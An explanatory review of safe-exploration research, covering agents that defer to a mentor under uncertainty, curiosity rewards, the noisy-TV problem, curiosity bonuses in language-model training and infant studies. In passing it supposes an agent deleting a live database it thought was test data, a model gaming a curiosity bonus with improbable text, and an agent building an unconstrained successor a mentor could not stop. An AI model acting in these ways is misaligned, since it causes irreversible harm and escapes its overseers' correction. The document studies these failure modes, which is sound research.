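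Without some such assumption, trial and error can't guarantee good results. Plaut and colleagues describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell them apart, so half the time it chooses wrongly and loses about one unit of reward on every later step. Its expected regret over T steps is therefore about T/2. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the word *trap* for a state that, once entered, forces regret to grow linearly. An agent that explores enough to be sure of finding the best policy will eventually try the actions that lead to traps too.

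*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent whose possible losses grow with its distance from familiar situations. If very distant situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always acts on the first step, whatever it sees, can have infinite expected regret from that step alone.

A mentor offers a way out because the agent can learn what a safe person would do without trying the alternatives.

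### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent, meaning that they ignore how much computing it would need. It starts with a list of world models, possibly infinite, and a probability for each. Every model predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far. At each step the agent does the following:

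1. It updates the probabilities of the models by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a chosen share β, such as 0.95.
3. It works out how much future reward each possible policy would earn in each of these models, and picks the policy whose worst result is best. Call that worst result Y. Future reward counts for less the later it comes, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
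4. It draws one world model at random according to its current probabilities, and likewise one model of how the mentor behaves. It computes X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
5. It draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2. It defers to the mentor if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The agent therefore defers when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case. The rule doesn't use surprisal, so a roll of the 1,000-sided die doesn't make the agent more likely to defer.

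An observation that conflicts with the agent's expectations shifts probability from the model it considered most likely to other models. The agent then needs more models for their combined probability to reach β, and the worst case in a larger set is usually worse.

### A toy case with three world models

Suppose the database agent has three models of what the table holds: dummy rows, real orders that a colleague copied over, or the live shop's orders. The reward figures below are invented, and the agent already knows how the mentor would behave.

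| | Dummy rows | Copied orders | Live shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before opening the table | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability after seeing the orders | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Value of deleting | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Value of leaving the table alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value of letting the mentor decide | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Suppose β is 0.95 and, before the agent opens the table, the "dummy rows" model alone accounts for at least that share of the agent's belief. Deleting is the best policy in that model and would earn 0.90, so Y is 0.90. The mentor would earn 0.85, so the agent deletes without asking.

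After the agent sees the orders, its two most probable models have a combined probability of only 0.89, so it has to consider all three. Deleting now has a worst-case value of 0.05 and leaving the table alone has one of 0.50, so Y is 0.50. Deferring to the mentor has a value 0.35 higher than Y, so the agent defers when Z is below 0.35. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, this happens 17.5% of the time. Otherwise, the agent leaves the table alone. If nothing changed, it would call the developer after about six steps on average. The delay does no harm here because the agent has a safe option in the meantime. If every policy had a worst-case value of zero, the agent would defer at once.

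The choice of β determines which possibilities the agent must plan for. The more confident agent from the earlier examples gave the live shop only a 7% chance after seeing the orders. It would still have to plan for the live shop if β were 0.95, because the other models cover only 93% of the probability, but it would ignore the live shop if β were 0.90.

The table also leaves out a good option, which is to read the server's name first and delete only if the name is right. The real agent can consider this because it chooses among whole plans. If the check is safe and informative under every model in the set, this plan has a good worst case and the agent has little reason to ask the mentor.

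### What the pessimistic agent achieves

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2. The agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, however close β is to 1.

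Their safety result concerns *unprecedented events*. An event E here can be anything that a program could recognise from the history and the agent's latest action, within set limits on time and memory. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, so that either the mentor does or it never happens:

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability that the agent gave the true world model at the start. The constant c comes from the proof, which uses an altered copy of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the data fit both models equally well, so the copy's probability remains a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the copy always stays in the set. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers.

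The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad, since it is equally suspicious of every simple event that has never happened before. The drawback is how pessimistic the agent may have to be. The product c × w is the copy's starting probability. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be one in 100 million. An agent that pessimistic has to plan for the worst of almost everything it can imagine, and might defer for a very long time before acting alone. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model starts with a higher probability.

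The performance result has a gap too, because it compares the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent already in a trap could therefore satisfy it, and only the safety result protects against traps. The performance result also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't show how long the agent takes to catch up.

### A simpler version from 2026

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect without computing a worst case in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the best future it expects is worth −1 or less.

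The arithmetic is short. If the agent gives probability p to being stuck at −L forever, its expected value is at most

(1 − p) − pL = 1 − (L + 1)p

With L at 999, the agent defers to the mentor by the time p reaches 0.2%. This rule is closer to a conflict-based trigger than the 2020 rule is, because the agent does not consider whether the mentor would do better.

The value of p rises when a moment is novel, meaning that a short program reading through the history could stop at exactly that point. For example, a short program could stop the first time a delete command targets a table of addresses. Stopping at the 4,817th time takes a program with more bits, and the agent gradually comes to treat the event as ordinary.

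Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event. A larger L makes the agent more timid. If L is at least 2^(K + C), for a constant C that does not depend on the event, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. The 2020 agent meets this condition only with high probability. But each additional bit in K doubles the L required, so avoiding complicated catastrophes requires an extremely timid agent.

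Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how fast the agent learns. On all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, its prospects are close to those of the best mentor or better, again judged from the agent's own position. To learn from the mentors, it hands over at random as well, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for a stretch of

ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps

where γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. The share of time under a mentor does fall to zero, but slowly. With γ at 0.99, so that the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead, this schedule would leave a mentor in charge about 70% of the time after a million steps and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

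An agent that defers to a mentor may never achieve a useful result that no mentor can achieve, because the caution that prevents unprecedented disasters can also prevent unprecedented successes. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who took over from the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

Computing probabilities over a vast list of world models is impractical. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of distance instead. On each step the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks the mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe on every step is the product of all the payoffs. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on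 each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

Sublinear regret is too weak, since the average risk per step can shrink while the total still adds up to certain disaster. The goal is for the total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as the planned number of steps T grows.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because nobody sees a probability of catastrophe, only whether one happened. It has to rely on what the mentor did in similar cases. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption behind this *local generalization*. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. For any two inputs x and x′,

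|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Copying what the mentor did in a similar case is therefore almost as safe as asking again. If a doctor judged a 3 mm spot on an X-ray harmless, a 3.1 mm spot in the same place is probably harmless too. L now stands for how quickly that safety can decrease as the cases become less similar.

Even this is not enough in general. The impossibility proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so asking about one section gives the agent no information about the others. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but there are so many that the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

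The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. The agent uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do, and occasionally asks the mentor at random so that the method keeps learning. It then finds the most similar earlier input on which the mentor chose the predicted action, and asks if that input is further away than a set distance ε. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps the added risk of each mistake below L × ε.

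Only cases where the mentor chose the *same* action count in this comparison. The database agent may have seen many tables of customer orders, but if the developer kept them all, those cases don't make deleting one familiar.

### Earning reward as well

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still be useless. The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions. In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can.

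Regret here has no gap for traps. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and then goes their own way. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret grows on every later step. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly like

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent follows from the safety result. Over T steps, the agent's total extra risk of ruin is about T^(−1/(2n + 2)), and ruin can cost up to T units of reward. Multiplying the two gives the bound. This is why the total risk had to vanish, as a constant risk of ruin would already have made regret linear.

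*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* gave an earlier regret bound for agents that ask for help in environments with traps, but only for a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states. The newer result allows infinitely many states, which matters because a real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. The older agent has the advantage that it can eventually do as well as possible even if its mentor does not, provided the mentor always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action.

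Sublinear growth means that, over a long enough run, the agent asks on a negligible share of steps and loses a negligible amount per step. The run length needed depends heavily on n. This considers only the power of T in the bound and ignores constants.

| Dimensions (n) | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million | Length of run at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
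| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

These bounds are upper limits on how often the agent asks for help, so it might ask far less in practice. But with more than a handful of dimensions, the theorem guarantees almost no independence within any realistic lifetime. The agent has to collect examples across the whole space of situations, and the number it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples would help considerably, since their agent starts with none and learns only by asking.

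### Where the assumptions could fail

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models. This assumption is almost harmless if the list of models includes every computable world, but no computer could work with such a list, so a practical agent would have a short one. If the database agent had no model in which it was connected to the live shop, no value of β would make it consider that possibility. The distance-based agents depend on a similar assumption, that their class of candidate policies includes the mentor's.

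All the safety results are relative to the mentor. If the developer would have deleted the orders too, the theorems do not rule out the agent deleting them. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for some use, it may be better to avoid that use.

Deferring to a mentor requires less of people than supervision does. A supervisor has to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions in time to intervene, whereas a mentor only has to avoid taking such actions themselves. But the mentor also has to cope with whatever the agent has already done. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem because each of their mentors takes over a situation that others created. For example, a careful engineer who inherits a half-finished migration with no backup may have no safe action left.

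The measure of similarity is probably the weakest point for today's agents. Plaut and colleagues' proofs require exact distances, and they compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. If the agent's description of a situation leaves out what changed, as the CoinRun agent's internal state apparently did, the situation will look familiar and the agent will not ask.

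Computation is a further obstacle. The pessimistic agent is feasible only with very simple sets of models, and the handcuffed agent is not computable at all. The distance-based algorithm needs a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class, which takes a lot of computation to build, and its designers say it is "not ready for practical usage". An engineer could use the same basic plan to build an agent that acts by default and asks when an approximate detector flags an input as unfamiliar, but that agent would lose the guarantee.

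Finally, all of these agents need a mentor who is available to answer. Liaw and Plaut studied what an agent can do alone if it can always do nothing for a reward of zero (*abstain*). Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Their agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and it acts only in situations within a trusted distance of those. It divides this region into small cells and stops acting in any cell where the results so far show that acting is harmful. The trusted distance grows with the logarithm of the planned number of steps, because a longer run can make up for larger losses.

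If inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, this agent's regret is sublinear. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every input is far from familiar ones. In that case, a single action might lose as much reward as the whole run could earn, but never acting might miss all of that reward, and the agent can't learn which is true by abstaining. The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is true for an agent looking at a table it has not touched but not for a robot holding a heavy box.

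## How curiosity turns surprise into a reason to explore

A curious agent explores further when something surprises it, instead of stopping to ask. Researchers build this into a learning agent by giving it a *curiosity reward* for meeting something it cannot yet predict, or for learning from it. Psychologists use "curiosity" more narrowly, to mean wanting the answer to a question, and most of these agents are not seeking the answer to one.

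### Curiosity in people

In 1960 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne traced curiosity to features of what a person encounters, such as novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. According to the summary in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, these features create uncertainty and raise arousal, and people prefer a moderate level of arousal. A developer who finds customer orders in a test database is above that level and looks for information to calm down, while one waiting for a slow test run is below it and opens a news site for stimulation.

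In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) objected that the theories of the 1960s could not explain why people choose to make themselves curious, as readers of detective novels do. They also did not specify which situations make people curious, or explain why curiosity is intense, short-lived, impulsive and often disappointing once satisfied. Loewenstein proposed instead that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people perceive an *information gap* between what they know or understand and what they want to know.

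Noticing a gap in one's knowledge takes some prior knowledge. Someone who has never heard of servers can't wonder which one they are connected to. Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, describe a person's knowledge as a set of questions. For each question, the person may know the answer, be aware of the question without knowing the answer, or be unaware of the question. Only the second state is an information gap. Surprise is distinct from curiosity but can make someone curious, because it is one of three things that draw attention to a question, along with the question's importance and how much it stands out.

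According to *Curiosity and Reward* (Marvin and Shohamy, 2016), Loewenstein theorized that people are more curious when they think the information will probably satisfy them. Marvin and Shohamy tested how far information works as a reward by showing 81 people 69 trivia questions, such as which poisonous snake smells like fresh cucumber. Participants could skip a question or wait 10 to 30 seconds for the answer, but skipping did not shorten the one-hour session. With each extra point of curiosity on a seven-point scale, the odds of waiting rose about fivefold. A week later, people were more likely to remember answers that had satisfied them more than their curiosity would have suggested. However, they rated their curiosity only after the waiting task, so their choices and the answers may have influenced the ratings.

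Golman and Loewenstein also distinguish wanting information for a decision from wanting it for itself. Standard economics covers only the first, and implies that information can never have negative value, since a person can always ignore it. But people turn down free medical tests to avoid thinking about the result, and they wait to learn the name of a snake they will never meet. In the database example, the decision depends on the server's name but not on what the customers bought, although someone might well be curious about their purchases.

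### Paying an agent for its prediction errors

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. A program that gets a reward only at the exit of a maze has nothing to guide it until it happens to find the exit. Researchers therefore add a second reward that the program can earn anywhere:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

The weight β sets how much exploring adds to the agent's reward. Unlike a trigger for asking, this reward is a training signal. The agent plays thousands of times, and its policy gradually shifts towards actions that have earned high rewards.

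The obvious curiosity reward is the size of the prediction error, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1990. But if the agent predicts every pixel of the next image, it gets paid for things that don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No agent can predict where each leaf will be, so it would earn a reward for watching them forever. Their method works as follows:

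1. A neural network turns each image s into a shorter list of features, φ(s).
2. A second network receives the features from before and after an action, and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this task favours features that help identify the action, so the leaves tend to drop out.
3. A third network receives the earlier features and the action, and predicts the later features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁).
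4. The agent gets a reward proportional to the squared error:

curiosity reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here η is a scaling factor. Pathak and colleagues tested the method in VizDoom, a set of tasks based on the shooting game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms and got no other reward. When the best route took 270 steps, the curious agent reached a perfect score, while the same learner without curiosity never found the vest. When the agents started 350 steps away, the curious one succeeded in 66% of runs and the others in none, though the researchers ran each version only three times.

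They also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying would have cut it off from new scenery. It got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through, because crossing it took 15 to 20 key presses in the right order and the agent had no sign that there was anything beyond.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the task reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Curious agents using features like Pathak's outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator. In some games, however, the curious agents did worse than random play.

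Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well in games because designers lay them out so that players see new things as they make progress. Tests in games therefore make curiosity look more useful than it would be in settings such as a company's servers, where nobody has arranged for the most novel command to be the most useful one.

### Random network distillation

Later in 2018, a different measure of novelty produced a much better-known result. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, stopped asking the agent to predict the future. They created a neural network f with random settings and never trained it. A second network, f̂, learned to copy its output on the images the agent had seen. The reward for a new image x is the copying error:

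curiosity reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The random network's output has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same image. A large error in predicting that output means the image is unfamiliar. Römer and colleagues treated such errors as a warning sign in robots, but here the agent receives a reward for them.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of correct steps between rewards. The table gives average final scores for this game and three others with rare rewards.

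| Game | Random network distillation | Prediction-error reward | No curiosity reward | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier method had beaten the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without watching demonstrations or reading the game's internal state. But the agent was nowhere near human level in Private Eye and found nothing in Pitfall!. It also failed to plan ahead. Finishing the first level of Montezuma's Revenge requires saving keys for two final doors, but the agent usually used them on easier ones.

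Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, the agent often began doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues think this may be because dangerous moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. The curiosity reward is higher for rare situations, whether they lead to treasure or death.

These scores are now dated, but researchers are still refining the method. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the random network's fixed output with samples from a normal distribution to make the reward more consistent.

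### The noisy-TV problem

The prediction-error agent scored 400 in Montezuma's Revenge, far below an agent with no curiosity. It had settled into moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had made the game repeat some of the agent's moves at random, so at the boundary the agent could never predict which room it would be in next. Each crossing therefore produced a prediction error, which earned the agent another reward.

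The *noisy-TV problem* is named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves. Suppose an agent can watch a screen that shows either 0 or 10 at random, or explore a maze whose layout it can learn. The best guess for the screen is 5, which is always wrong by 5, so the average squared error can't fall below 25. If the agent guesses 0, then 3, then 5, its error on the screen reaches that minimum and can fall no further, while its error in the maze halves with each visit.

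| Visit | Average error at the screen | Error in the maze | Improvement at the screen | Improvement in the maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 64 | – | – |
| 2 | 29 | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

An agent rewarded for its errors prefers the maze at first. From the third visit on, the screen gives a reward of 25 and the maze gives 16 or less, so the agent stays with the screen and leaves part of the maze unlearned. If the agent is instead rewarded for reducing its errors, the screen soon gives no reward, while the maze keeps giving one until the agent has learned it.

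Burda and colleagues built the thought experiment in a simulated maze, with a television and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although agents that trained long enough sometimes learned to reach the goal. They point out that in a random environment, even an agent with a perfect model receives an average reward equal to the entropy of what happens next. An agent rewarded this way would roll the 1,000-sided die forever, because each roll would bring a reward of about 10 bits.

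Pathak's features solve part of the problem. The curious agent in VizDoom still got a perfect score when white noise covered 40% of its view, because the noise did not depend on its actions. The features help less if the agent holds the remote control, since its actions then affect the picture.

Another remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it, which would reduce the screen's reward from 25 to 0. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in small grid worlds with a television that the agent could switch on. The television barely affected this agent's exploration, but it greatly reduced the number of places that a plain prediction-error agent visited. An agent that subtracts noise still has to learn how noisy each thing is, and it may be drawn to the noise until it does.

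### Paying for learning progress

Schmidhuber moved from rewarding errors to rewarding improvement in 1991. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes the general version in terms of data compression, since any regularity that helps predict data also helps store it in fewer bits. The agent keeps everything it has observed, and part of its computing time goes into compressing that record. Whenever it finds a better way to do so, it gets a reward:

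curiosity reward = bits needed before − bits needed now

A reinforcement learner then chooses actions that it expects to lead to more such savings. It is rewarded only for finding patterns that it can find but hasn't yet. It gets no reward in permanent darkness, where its record is already as short as it can be, or in front of static, because no record of static can be shortened.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner developed a related measure for robots in 2007, but such methods remained hard to use at scale. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and Burda and colleagues chose random networks partly to avoid the computation this would require.

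A cheaper version appeared in September 2025. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, start from the difficulty that a single observation is a poor guide to improvement. When the agent's guess for the screen moves from 3 to 5, its error falls from 49 to 25 if the screen shows 10, but rises from 9 to 25 if the screen shows 0. Real learning can therefore look like a loss. Their solution is a second network that learns how large the predictor's errors were, on average, before its latest update:

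curiosity reward = expected error before the update − actual error now

Both errors are on a logarithmic scale. The agent visited an average of 1,434 of the 2,176 positions in a simulated maze when one wall showed random pixels. In Montezuma's Revenge, it began to score within 20 million steps, whereas random network distillation needed 50 million.

The clearest comparison is a driving task with a car on a hill, where each state combines the car's position and speed. In the noisy version, the agent could also choose to see random observations. The figures show how much of the range of states each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

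| What the agent is paid for | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Error on Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |

Learning progress held up best against noise, but without noise it did worse than four of the six other methods. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was also small compared with the spread between runs. Random network distillation also did worse with noise, although its prediction target contains no randomness. This is probably because random observations keep giving it inputs it hasn't been trained on.

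Learning progress has other weaknesses that noise tests don't reveal. If an agent needs a hundred visits to a place before its error first falls, it earns no reward for the first ninety-nine, and during those visits it can't distinguish the place from the static. Schmidhuber's agent drops whatever seems impossible to compress based on its experience so far, so it can give up on something it would eventually have learned.

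An agent can also improve by learning things that don't matter. The database agent could earn a steady reward for memorising delivery addresses, since every address it learned would reduce its error. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, but acknowledges that this ignores the harm curiosity might do.

Finally, measured progress is only an estimate. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, and zero when the agent has learned nothing. The reward can still be large when the gain is small. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* describes WorldLLM, a language-model system that writes hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it explores. The version of WorldLLM based on learning progress did worse than the one based on prediction error, because progress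 was hard to estimate.

### Expected information gain

Instead of waiting to see whether it has learned something, an agent can work out in advance how much it expects to learn. For each action a, it imagines the possible observations o, calculates the Bayesian surprise of each one, and averages them by probability:

expected information gain(a) = Σ p(o | a) × KL[P(M | o) ‖ P(M)]

Like the fair die, a screen that the agent knows to be random has an expected gain of zero.

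In the database example, the agent starts out 99% sure that it is on the test server. Opening the table has an expected gain of only about 0.04 bits, because the agent thinks it will almost certainly find dummy rows. After it sees the orders, its belief that it is on the production server rises to 45%. Reading the server's name then has an expected gain of about 0.99 bits, if the name identifies the server conclusively. That is a good reason to run a read-only check. But like Bayesian surprise, expected gain gives a confident agent little reason to look in the first place.

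The calculation requires a probability for every candidate model of the world, which takes a lot of computation when the observations are images. VIME, a 2016 method, approximates the calculation with a neural network. It scored 46% on the VizDoom task that Pathak's agent mastered, but the two used different learning algorithms.

Expected information gain also treats every bit as equally valuable. Suppose 1,000 customers are equally likely to have placed the oldest order. Finding out which one did would yield about 10 bits, ten times as much as learning the server's name, but wouldn't help the agent decide whether to delete the table. The value-of-information rule for asking avoids this problem because it counts only answers that could improve the agent's next action. Golman and Loewenstein distinguish wanting information for a decision, as under this rule, from wanting it for its own sake,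 as under a pure curiosity reward.

### How well the rewards match human curiosity

Rewarding an agent for prediction error almost reverses Loewenstein's theory, in which people find a gap in their knowledge unpleasant and feel relief when they close it. The agent is instead rewarded for having the gap, and its reward falls as it learns. That is why it gets stuck watching the noisy television. Learning progress matches the theory better because it rewards closing the gap, and expected information gain adds the expectation that an answer will be worth having.

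The larger difference is that an information gap concerns a specific question. Someone who finds the orders wonders whether this is the live shop, and knows roughly what would settle it. A high error from Pathak's predictor means only that the next image was not as expected. The error from random network distillation is even less specific, because it measures how poorly one network copies meaningless numbers from another. Neither reward gives the agent a question it could ask a person. Both rewards are closer to Berlyne's novelty and surprise than to Loewenstein's gap.

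Boredom also differs between curious programs and people. When a program has learned all it can from a place, its reward there drops to zero, so its boredom is just the absence of curiosity. In Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know*, Loewenstein says human boredom is a separate signal that part of the brain is going to waste, not the absence of curiosity.

Some recent systems do investigate specific questions. WorldLLM's hypotheses are sentences that an observation can contradict. AutoDiscovery, which explores scientific data sets, has a language model state how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment. It then uses the change in belief, called Bayesian surprise, to choose what to investigate next. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing its own questions, although people still supply the data.

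### Curiosity rewards for language models

Curiosity rewards have recently spread to language model training, where they address a different problem. Developers often train a model by rewarding correct final answers to maths problems. A model trained this way tends to settle early on a few familiar ways of reasoning and stop trying others.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, pay the model extra for answers that it finds improbable itself. The bonus B is the average surprisal of the tokens in the answer, and the total reward is

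r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward for correctness. The scaling factor α sets how quickly the bonus grows, κ caps it at a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that the researchers reduce during training. The cap is there because a model could otherwise collect the bonus by writing improbable nonsense, which would make the model its own noisy television.

For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the bonus is capped at a third. A confident answer with a bonus of 0.1 earns 1.1 if it is correct and −0.9 if it is wrong. An unusual answer with a bonus of 0.3 earns 1.3 or −0.7. The agent therefore earns the most for an unusual correct answer and the least for a confident mistake.

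The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, and tested it on four sets of competition problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Reward for correct answers | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| The same with the curiosity bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |

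Ordinary training produced a gain of 39 points, and the bonus added 2.4 more. Each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so the improvement there is less than one extra problem per attempt and might well change with another training run. The results depended heavily on the bonus schedule, with the average staying at 48.2 when the bonus was constant. The best result came from keeping the bonus high early on and then cutting it abruptly.

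A side result about confidence may matter more for agents that ask. Early in ordinary training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This difference shrank and finally disappeared as training continued, which Dai and colleagues call "calibration collapse". With the bonus, the difference remained. A trigger based on token probabilities would be useless in a model whose confidence is no longer related to whether it is right, so the choice of training reward can affect whether such a trigger works.

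*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly rewards improbable reasoning steps, with a penalty to keep a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the reward. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, objects to calling either method curiosity, because both score only the model's own text. The objection is fair, but it matters more for an agent with tools than for a model solving maths problems, which offer little outside world to explore. Training an agent with tools to vary its reasoning might not give it the environmental curiosity that Engländer and colleagues tested for.

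To separate the two, the paper proposes giving an agent several actions that are equally useful for the task. A curious agent should prefer the most informative one, and that preference should disappear when researchers switch off the curiosity signal. The paper also reports a 2026 attempt by Elmoznino and colleagues to reward actions for how much they help a fixed model learn from its context. This worked only when the actions did not change the environment, a condition met by reading a server's name but not by deleting a table.

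*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses the agent's uncertainty directly while it works, without a reward. When the phone agent is unsure what to do in an unfamiliar app, it looks up outside information and writes a reference card for that app. This helps it decide what to do without interrupting anyone.

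## Investigating compared with asking

The phone agent that looks up an unfamiliar app spares its user a question. But investigating can't always replace asking, because the two provide different kinds of information and fail in different ways.

| | Investigating | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent seeks | A fact about the world, such as the name of the server | A fact someone else knows, a decision, or what that person wants |
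| Who supplies it | The environment, in response to the agent's own actions | A mentor |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the agent, in time and computing, but also anyone harmed by a careless experiment | The person interrupted and anyone waiting for the work |
| What happens under noise | An agent rewarded for prediction errors keeps returning to the noise | An agent with a surprisal trigger keeps asking about it, and the person may stop answering carefully |
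| What happens when an error cannot be undone | A single bad experiment can be final | The agent avoids the error if it waits and the mentor is right |

Noise causes trouble in both columns because it stays surprising even when an agent can learn nothing from it. Curious and cautious agents both do better with a signal that depends on what they can still learn. Changing the signal doesn't solve the problem in the last row, because it can't make an experiment reversible.

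### What infants do

Human infants both investigate and ask. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) studied investigation in 110 infants aged 11 months. In one experiment, 40 infants watched an object behave normally or seem to do something impossible. For example, a ball rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, where a wall blocked its path. When the experimenter removed the screen, the ball was either resting against the wall or beyond it.

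All the infants had ten seconds to look at the result. The experimenter then showed them that the object made a sound, such as a squeak, and tested whether they looked towards it when the sound played again. Infants who had seen the impossible event learned the connection, while the others showed no sign of learning it. Two follow-up experiments ruled out simpler explanations. Infants did not look towards the object when they heard an unfamiliar sound, so they were not just staring at something strange. They also did not learn the sound of a different toy introduced after the trick, so the surprise had not simply made them more alert.

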